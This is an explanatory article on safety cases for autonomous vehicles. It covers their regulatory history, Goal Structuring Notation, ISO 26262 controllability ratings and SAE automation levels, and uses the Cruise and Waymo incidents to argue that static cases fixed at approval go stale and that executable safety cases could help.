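# Why safety cases written at design time fall short for autonomous systems, and how executable safety cases could help

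## What is a safety case, and how is one built before a system is used?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, nuclear plants, railways and medical devices, and in several of these industries a regulator must accept the case before the system may operate. The practice developed around machinery that people operated and could take control of. It now extends to driverless cars and other systems that run with nobody ready to step in.

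Most safety cases are static. People judge the claims when they approve the system, and afterwards the case changes only when people revise it. Some engineers propose executable safety cases instead. These have the same parts but are machine-readable, and software re-evaluates at least some of the claims using data about the running system.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops before it enters a closed lane". The argument is the chain of smaller claims meant to establish a larger one. Evidence, such as test results, calculations and inspection records, supports the smallest claims. Context gives the conditions under which a claim is meant to hold, and an assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, distinguishes the argument from the safety case, which also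 includes the documents the argument cites. When a case covers other properties as well as safety, engineers call it an assurance case.

### From fixed rules to argued cases

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, all of which the British government accepted (Barrell, 1992). The offshore rules of the time were prescriptive, meaning they specified the measures an operator had to take. According to The Independent, Cullen found that the Department of Energy had never moved beyond narrow regulations under a 1971 act, and that its approach had held back offshore safety by "many years". Onshore, British law had since 1974 favoured goal-setting rules, which state the required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it.

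Goal-setting makes compliance harder to prove, because an inspector can see whether a platform has a required valve but can't see at a glance whether the whole platform is safe enough. Cullen's scheme put the burden of proof on the operators, who, as Mansfield (1992) describes it, had to regulate themselves and demonstrate that they were doing so. The resulting regulations date from November 1992. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, each installation needed its own safety case. The case had to show that the operator had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that its measures would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted case.

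HSE reported a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The risk finding calls for some caution because it came from the figures in a limited number of safety cases, so it rests more on operators' calculations than on accident counts. It was also hard to separate the effect of the regulations from the shock of the disaster. Of 21 companies in HSE's survey, nine said the regulations directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen Report as the main influence.

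The United States kept a prescriptive regime offshore. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 led to calls for one closer to Britain's, as the legal scholar John Paterson describes in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*.

Vehicle regulators have recently turned to safety cases too. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules consist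 of a template that countries may adopt and a regulation that binds the countries applying it. The regulation is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

### Hazard, risk and the target

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a car heading into a lane where people are working. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a car that clips a cone every month may carry less risk than one that hits a worker once in ten years.

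The target level of safety is the risk limit or performance standard that the safety case must show the system meets. Regulators set it differently. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), treats a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This appears to be a lower standard, since not every manually driven vehicle has a careful driver.

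The same regulation defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is designed to work, including weather, place, time of day, and types of road and traffic. It also distinguishes functional safety from operational safety. Functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise even when every part is in working order, such as when fog hides an object or the software fails to recognise it.

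Many failures to recognise an object come from machine-learned components, software that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out rule by rule. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the standard account in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The engineers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that an unknown function f links them. Training adjusts the parameters of another function, h, until its answers on the examples are as close as possible to the correct ones. Safety depends on how h behaves on inputs that were not used in training. Reviewers can check conventional software against a detailed specification, but for a machine-learned component the examples largely take the place of the specification, and no collection of examples covers everything a camera might see on a public road.

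### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were almost entirely prose. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of the University of York's research, describes them as unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to present the argument as a diagram, and it is now the most common notation for doing so. The reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

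GSN has six main elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence and makes no claim of its own. Context is drawn as a box with rounded ends. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is what SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the reason for choosing a claim or strategy. A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has not yet developed that line of argument.

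Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and runs from a goal down to its strategy, sub-goals or evidence. A hollow arrowhead means "in the context of" and leads to a context, an assumption or a justification. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument below where they attach, but a justification applies only to its own element.

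When an author uses arrows to show that two sub-goals support a goal, they are making the strong claim that the goal is true if both sub-goals are. Likewise, when they cite evidence for a claim, they are asserting that the evidence is sufficient to support it. SCSC states that GSN does not establish the truth of an argument and that readers must decide for themselves how far to believe the top claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) similarly notes that the notation shows the structure of an argument but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

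### A driverless car at road works

The developer of a driverless car might want to show that it "handles road works acceptably safely". The elements below would make up a small GSN diagram for that claim. The example and its figures are invented, but the perception part follows the pattern of the road-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use to explain their method.

| Label | Element | Statement |
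|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The car handles road works acceptably safely |
| C1 | Context for G1 | City streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without snow |
| C2 | Context for G1 | "Acceptably safely" means at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver |
| St1 | Strategy for G1 | Argue over what the car must do at a closure: detect it, plan around it, and stop when unsure |
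| J1 | Justification for St1 | Every hazard in the hazard analysis traces to one of these tasks |
| A1 | Assumption for G2 | The test images represent real sites |
| A2 | Assumption for St1 | Road crews mark closures in the usual way |
| G2 | Goal under St1 | The car detects the cones in time |
| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | Detector results on images from 3,000 approaches to road works |
| G3 | Goal under St1 | The car plans a path that keeps clear of the closed area and of oncoming traffic |
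| Sn2 | Solution for G3 | Results from simulated closures and from a test track |
| G4 | Goal under St1 | The car stops safely when unsure |
| Sn3 | Solution for G4 | Track tests with hidden, fallen and contradictory cones |

"Unsure" needs a definition that engineers can test. Here it means the detector's confidence score falls below a set threshold or the planner finds no acceptable path. "Stops safely" means the car reaches a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

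The top of the case is an inference that, within C1 and C2, if G2, G3, G4 and A2 are all true, then G1 is true. G1 may still be true if one of them is false. For example, suppose a crew has closed a lane with a parked van and some tape, which makes A2 false. The car may well cope with the closure, but the case no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that it will.

### From hazard analysis to approval

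The team starts the safety case by listing the hazards, which are the ways a car at road works could hurt someone: it enters the closed lane and hits a worker, it swerves into oncoming traffic, or it brakes so hard that the driver behind runs into it. The team then traces each hazard back to its possible causes. The detector can fail on cones in the same ways that Paterson and colleagues describe for road signs. It may miss a cone, put it in the wrong place, or mistake it for something else.

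The team then turns hazards into safety requirements. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers about 7 metres (13.9 × 0.5) before the brakes act and about 24 metres (13.9² ÷ (2 × 4)) while braking, so it needs about 31 metres to stop. The team adds a margin for wet roads and requires the detector to find the cones from at least 40 metres away on at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches, which makes the claim "detects the cones in time" testable.

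Once the requirements are settled, the team can draft the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends doing this alongside the design of the vehicle, so that the team can still change the design if it finds a gap in the reasoning. But *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that teams sometimes draw the GSN diagram afterwards to document their decisions.

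The team next gathers evidence, and a machine-learned component needs a lot of it. Paterson and colleagues set out a six-stage process called AMLAS. The team defines the scope of the component's safety role, turns system requirements into requirements on the learned model, justifies the data, justifies the training, verifies the model on inputs it has not seen, and checks it again once it is part of the complete system. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 safety evidence artefacts from the process for a single component.

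In the road-works case, suppose the detector finds the cones from 40 metres on all 3,000 test approaches. If its true miss rate were one in 1,000, the chance of it missing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore supports the requirement with 95% confidence. This calculation treats the approaches as independent samples of the sites the car will meet, which is a statistical form of assumption A1. If most of the images came from dry summer days, the 95% would apply only to those conditions, and the test would provide little evidence about detection in rain.

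Independent reviewers then test the argument. SCSC recommends that they look for reasons to doubt it as well as to accept it, because authors tend to be biased towards their own conclusions. In this case, a reviewer might well ask where the figure of 999 in 1,000 came from and whether a careful human driver would do better.

Another good objection is that the road-works case has no claim about independence. In a small example in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) argue that a heating system is safe because its control and monitoring functions are both safe and the two are independent. In the road-works case, if low sun makes the detector miss the cones and still report high confidence, G2 fails, and the safe stop in G4 never begins because the car is not "unsure". The developer would have to add such situations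 to the track tests in Sn3, or give the car another way to notice the closure.

Finally, an authority decides whether to accept the case. Baily (1996) explains in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that offshore operators could not begin operations until HSE's own specialists had assessed and formally accepted their case. Under the new UN rules, either an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's case, depending on the country.

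### What is static about the result

Regulators expect safety cases to be kept up to date after approval. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires project teams to maintain "through-life" cases, and the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. But a safety case is still static in that readers judge each claim as true or false at a particular time, using evidence the developer gathered before the system entered use, and that judgement stands until somebody reopens it.

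In the road-works case, G2 counts as true because a reviewer read the results in Sn1, thought A1 reasonable and agreed. The diagram is not connected to the car. Paterson and colleagues observe that the arguments in a safety case hold only while their contexts hold, yet nothing in a static case checks whether they do. A car might meet ten thousand closures in its first year without the case changing. Even if half the contractors in the city replaced their cones with a barrier that appears in none of the test images, Sn1 would still record 3,000 approaches without a miss.

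## What did these cases assume about the person in charge?

The developer of the car at the road works would have less to prove if the car had a driver. Suppose a steering fault pulls the car towards the closed lane. A driver would probably feel the wheel turn and pull it back, and the developer could allow for that when deciding how reliable the steering had to be. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, gives car makers a formal way to do this.

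### How a driver lowers the rating

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales in each situation where it could arise. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation when the hazard occurs. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, with C3 the hardest.

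Together the three classes give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the company must design and check the parts that prevent the hazard. ASIL D is the strictest level and ASIL A the least strict. Below A comes QM, for quality management, which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, reproduce the standard's full table. These are its rows for the most severe hazards, S3:

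| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

According to Becker and colleagues, C2 means that 90–99% of drivers can avert the hazard, and C3 means that fewer than 90% can. This implies 99% or more for C1. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's annex for the 90% figure.

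The steering fault could kill a road worker, so its severity is S3. If the car passes road works often enough for an exposure rating of E4, the hazard gets ASIL D when only 80% of drivers could correct the steering in time, C when 95% could, and B when 99.5% could.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, discussed below, points out that the level in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 because drivers can handle it therefore lowers the requirement as much as making the dangerous situation one class rarer.

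However, the scale gives the same rating, C3, to a hazard that 85% of drivers can avoid and a hazard that nobody can avoid. If the first kind occurs 100 times, drivers fail to prevent harm in 15 cases. Without drivers, all 100 cases could end in harm, almost seven times as many, and the rating would still be C3.

Becker and colleagues' study of driver-assistance functions for a 40-foot city bus shows how much a real analysis can depend on the driver. Hazards involving pedestrians and cyclists typically scored higher for severity and exposure than they would for a car, but the trained operator's skill offset the increase, and no function reached ASIL D. Becker and colleagues caution that the offset may not hold for a bus without a trained operator. Many of their recommended safety measures also include warning the driver.

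### Where the fallback passes to the system

Whether a developer can count on a driver depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, provided the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. Level 5 removes that limit, so the car can drive itself in any road conditions a human driver could manage.

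SAE International defines the fallback as the response to a serious failure or to leaving the design domain. Either someone resumes driving or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. Responsibility for the fallback moves from the person to the system at Level 4. A car that can pull onto the shoulder by itself, but only where there is one, is still Level 3, because a person has to handle the fallback in places without a shoulder.

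Many driverless cars can call a remote assistant. In one of SAE's examples, a car reports that it can't get past road works, and a person elsewhere sends it a new path. The car still does all the driving, and the assistant supplies information or advice when something prompts the exchange, so the assistant isn't a fallback. If the car misidentifies something with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help. A remote driver differs from an assistant by steering and braking in real time.

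The assistant can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", which overruled the car's safe automatic response, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and these findings are preliminary.

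### What the machine has to prove instead

Most controllability ratings go up when there is no driver to rely on. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that they will generally reach C3 from Level 3 onwards, since the person on board may be blind or may never have learned to drive. The steering hazard that was rated ASIL C or B with a capable driver is then rated ASIL D.

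The higher rating affects parts unrelated to automation. A driverless car often uses the brakes and steering of an ordinary model, whose makers assumed that a driver would help. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers have to reanalyse these parts against the stricter requirements. The car also needs enough redundancy that no single fault can stop it from reaching a minimal risk condition, which makes it more complex and expensive.

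A driverless vehicle isn't automatically rated C3, though, because controllability also covers people outside the vehicle. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) assessed a driverless vehicle that follows road-maintenance crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at about 10 km/h. They first rated the requirement to stay on the shoulder ASIL D, which led to high ratings for the sensors, control software and steering. They then limited the steering angle so that a faulty vehicle would drift into the traffic lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The ASIL D rating moved to the steering limit, and the requirement to stay on the shoulder dropped to ASIL B.

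In the same analysis, obstacle detection scored only QM, because people could generally get out of the way of such a slow vehicle. The analysis thus relied on passing motorists and pedestrians as the human fallback instead of a driver, though they had not agreed to that role. This is reasonable at 10 km/h on a hard shoulder, but a worker facing away from a car doing 50 km/h has little chance of avoiding it. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies a similar procedure inside a vehicle depot. It rates speeds below 10 mph separately from higher ones, and areas with restricted pedestrian access separately from open ones.

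*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the use of controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the machine's own fallback instead. It calls this transferability and divides it into four classes. T0 is a seamless transfer to a fully redundant backup, T1 is a reliable but reduced fallback, T2 is a partial or uncertain one, and T3 is the absence of any workable fallback. The transfer must finish before the fault can cause a hazardous event and must not create new hazards.

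They also compare the fallback a car has on paper with the one it can achieve in a particular place:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose a designer claims T1 because the car can pull onto the shoulder after a camera fails. At the road works, a barrier blocks the shoulder, so the car can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the developer must qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the car away from such places. A gap of two or more makes the claim invalid for those conditions.

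Shinde and colleagues want the class to depend on the lower end of a confidence interval for the fallback's success rate. They leave the thresholds for others to calibrate, but the old controllability percentages give a rough idea of how much testing this could require. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback works at least 90% of the time, a developer needs 29 independent trials without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Showing that it works at least 99% of the time takes 299. The developer needs that evidence for each type of fault in each set of conditions. At the 99% level, ten types of fault and twenty sets of conditions would take 59,800 trials, only to show that the fallback matches what the rating used to assume about a good driver.

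### The jobs nobody wrote down

Controllability describes how well a person reacts to a hazard the engineers have already listed, but drivers also dealt with things the engineers had not listed. *Assuring the safety of autonomous systems through human-centered executable assurance cases*, a doctoral project that began in 2021, starts from the observation that existing methods rely on a human who can take over in an emergency.

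One of these jobs was noticing that something had changed. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left. At Level 2 the driver feels the pull and corrects it, but at Level 4 the system has to detect it. A driver can also see that rain has turned to snow, even if nobody has told them the car's design domain excludes snow.

Drivers also improvised. In SAE's example, a Level 3 car meets a crash scene it can't handle, and the person takes over and drives around it. At the road works, a driver might follow a worker's hand signals onto the wrong side of the road, or ask through the window whether it was safe to pass. The driver also decided when to stop altogether, including after an event that made no sense.

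Safety cases for ordinary cars could leave out the driver's abilities because ISO 26262 assumes a driver in a fit condition with normal training. In effect, the driving licence served as the evidence. A driverless car needs explicit claims and tests for each of these abilities, and a developer can only write them for situations that somebody has thought of.

### Arguing for a safe stop

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for making part of this argument. It splits the top claim of the safety case into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it ends up outside. The second claim covers much of what the driver used to do, and it has three parts.

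The first is that the system recognises when it is leaving its design domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it can't do this perfectly. For example, a car that can't measure rainfall directly might treat its automatic wipers switching to their fastest setting as the limit. That is acceptable if the wipers switch before the rain reaches the real limit, but the car will then stop in some weather it could have handled. Engineers must also check whether the system recognises the boundary too late, recognises one that isn't there, or keeps switching back and forth. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so simulation and analysis may have to cover the rest.

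Next, the developer needs a strategy for what the system does outside the domain. A robot submarine that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car can't change the weather, so in snow it will usually have to find somewhere to stop. The third part covers the transitions, which can fail if the system reacts too slowly or tries to hand control to an operator who isn't there. SACE recognises that carrying on autonomously outside the domain may then be the safest option left.

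Under SAE's definition, even a stop in a live traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition, so the safety case has to show why a particular stop is safe enough in its location. SACE adds that the engineers who make this judgement do not bear the risk, so they should record and communicate their reasons.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide argument templates for the software that decides when to fall back. Their safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. In the road-works car, the environment guard might look for snow, the health guard for a dirty camera, and the behaviour guard for a planned path that crosses the cones. Developers using the templates also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and justify how the guards are combined. The combination is hard to justify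 if all the guards rely on the same camera.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the collision from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis, both commissioned by Cruise.

A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, at 21.7 mph and without braking, and the impact threw her towards the taxi. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to the technical report, braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the taxi sent its braking command about half a second later. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

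The car was stationary, and staying there could have counted as a minimal risk condition. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car set off again to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath. Cruise says the car dragged her approximately 20 feet, and Fortune (2024) reported that she suffered severe injuries. Remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over.

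The technical report identified no hardware or software failure. The ISO 26262 rating covers hazards from malfunctions, so even a flawless ASIL D process could have missed this hazard. The problem was that the fallback relied on the same perception as the rest of the driving. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never classified or tracked them. The technical report acknowledges that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

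Under ISO 26262, as Becker and colleagues explain, engineers may count an external safety measure towards controllability only if it is independent of the system they are rating. To see why, using invented figures, suppose the main system misjudges one scene in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen in one scene in 100,000. If the fallback also fails in half of the scenes that the main system misjudges, both fail in about one scene in 2,000, or 50 times as often. A driver's eyes were not perfectly independent of the car's cameras, since fog affects both, but they didn't depend on the car's software.

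A different measurement, wheel slip, limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin, and the car detected this and slowed to a stop. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Staying put would have required much less of the car's perception. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. But a car that always stays where it stops can block an ambulance, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. Neither staying put nor pulling over is safe in every case, so the developer has to show that the car can choose correctly between them.

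### How good was the human fallback?

A driver who always watches the road and reacts in time is the wrong comparison for driverless cars. Hawkins and colleagues report that people taking over an automated car have needed around 35 seconds to steady its steering. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 490 metres in that time. SAE requires a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the driver to take over, which may be far too short. People are also bad at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, they lose the skills they would need in an emergency, and some intervene when the system is working correctly.

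The best-known example is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. The car had a safety operator behind the wheel whose job was to intervene. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

SAE's levels describe the role a person is meant to play, so they don't reflect such lapses, and a driver who stops watching the road is still classed as the driver. Controllability ratings can have the same weakness. Stolte and colleagues say their controllability and severity ratings came purely from expert judgement.

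Inattention can change the rating. Suppose 95% of attentive drivers would correct the steering fault at the road works, which gives C2 and ASIL C. If people supervising an automated car are attentive only 80% of the time, and never react in time when inattentive, only 76% (0.95 × 0.8) would correct the fault. That gives C3, so the steering should have met ASIL D even with somebody at the wheel.

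## Why does a case fixed at approval stop being reliable?

Suppose the developer of the road-works car has written a claim for every job the driver used to do, and the reviewers have accepted them all. The case describes one version of the car in the city as it was on the day of approval, and both the car and the city will change. Even if they didn't, a case written before a system operates relies on predictions of how the system and its operators will behave. For that reason alone, Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider it almost inevitable that the case will need updating.

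### When the street no longer fits the case

The road-works case applies to snow-free city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h (C1) and assumes that crews mark closures in the usual way (A2). The developer can give the car a way to detect snow, but no sensor measures whether a closure is "usual". If the city's main contractor starts marking closures with parked vans and tape, A2 becomes false, but the car still meets every condition in C1, so nothing triggers a stop.

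*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) explains that designers can only partly define what an autonomous system should achieve. A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, but an autonomous system has to make the same decisions without a person's understanding of the context.

A car can also detect that it has reached a limit and still respond badly. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. It affected up to 3,791 cars, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might detect a flooded lane that it might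 not be able to cross, and slow down without stopping.

### Unfamiliar images

A street can stay within the stated conditions and still differ from what a machine-learned detector was trained on. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives examples from TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. Its neural network estimates how far the aircraft has strayed from the centreline, and its training covered clear and overcast weather. The anomalies include shadows, an obscured centreline and a runway intersection with no centreline. All of these can occur in clear weather, so limiting the system to good weather wouldn't exclude them.

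Even a rare type of road closure can push the detector's miss rate past the limit in the safety case. The road-works case allows the detector to miss the cones on one approach in 1,000. Suppose it never misses ordinary cones but misses half of the closures marked with a new plastic barrier. If 2% of closures use the barrier, the detector misses 1% of all closures (0.02 × 0.5), ten times the limit. If only one closure in 500 used it, the miss rate would still reach the limit.

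### New software, old evidence

If the developer retrains the detector to recognise the barrier, the 3,000 approaches in Sn1 become evidence about a version that no longer drives the car. Engineers can run the recorded images through the new version, which takes little effort and catches many new faults. But the 95% confidence figure depended on the images being unseen, and they no longer count as unseen once engineers have used them to choose between versions. Recordings also can't show what happens when the new version brakes earlier or takes a different path, because the cameras would then have recorded a different scene.

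An update can also introduce a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. It covers only the software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that the August release introduced the fault. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event by monitoring its fleet.

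The November release doesn't seem to have solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Better driving software might not have prevented all of them. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

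### Combinations that nobody assessed

Systems from different companies increasingly have to work together, which changes the conditions each one operates in. Engineers then have to establish the safety of each system again (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024, *I came, I saw, I certified*).

Suppose one company's car is unsure about the cones at the road works and stops in its lane, as G4 requires. A second company's car treats it as an obstacle and steers around it, into the closed lane. Each company may have tested its own car thoroughly in ordinary traffic without testing the two together. If five companies each have four software versions on the road, there are 160 pairs of versions from different companies, and each additional version adds 16 more. Each company controls only its own cars, and none would normally see the others' safety cases.

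### Practical drift

The car can also become less safe as its operators make small trade-offs between safety and performance. Each one seems harmless at first but removes a little of the safety margin. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the term "practical drift" for the way a system's safety in operation departs from the level of risk that was acceptable at approval. The system appears safe because there are no accidents, but the risk is higher than anyone approved.

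Denney and Pai's main example is an aircraft that taxis itself. Its operators let it stray further from the centreline in good weather to free the runway sooner. They compare this to driving with the traffic when everyone is speeding, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier. They stress that nobody involved is trying to undermine safety.

The stopping distances at the road works show how drift can go unnoticed. With a reaction time of half a second, the car needs about 31 metres to stop on a dry road. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres (13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 3)). That is only about 1 metre less than the 40 metres at which the detector must find the cones.

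Passengers then complain that the car brakes for things that aren't there, so the engineers make the software wait another tenth of a second before braking. Nothing goes wrong, and over the next year they add another tenth twice more. With a reaction time of now 0.8 seconds, the car stops in 35 metres on a dry road but needs 43 metres on a wet one.

The detector still finds the cones from 40 metres, so the result in Sn1 still holds. In a dry summer the car could pass thousands of closures without an accident, and with fewer complaints the changes would look like an improvement. The problem might first appear on a wet evening when a worker is standing just behind the first cone.

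People's habits change too. In an example from Kelly and McDermid, a warning buzzer sounds in a train cab more often than it needs to, and the driver learns to cancel it by instinct and carry on. The safety case assumed that drivers would act on the buzzer, which is no longer true even though nobody has altered the train. The same could happen to a remote assistant who answers hundreds of routine queries a day.

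But a departure from the case isn't always dangerous. Denney and Pai observe that a system sometimes performs better with no loss of safety, even though part of its safety argument no longer holds. It may then be right to change the case and leave the system alone. The absence of accidents isn't enough to distinguish this situation from drift, so somebody has to measure how much of the margin is left.

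### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of its cars' repeated trouble with road works that year. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars.

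Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Because of the second cause, a car could recognise a closure and still drive into it. In the invented road-works case, that would be a failure of the path planning in G3, and even a perfect detector result in Sn1 would not reveal it.

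Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also let remote assistants do more to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce this risk, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

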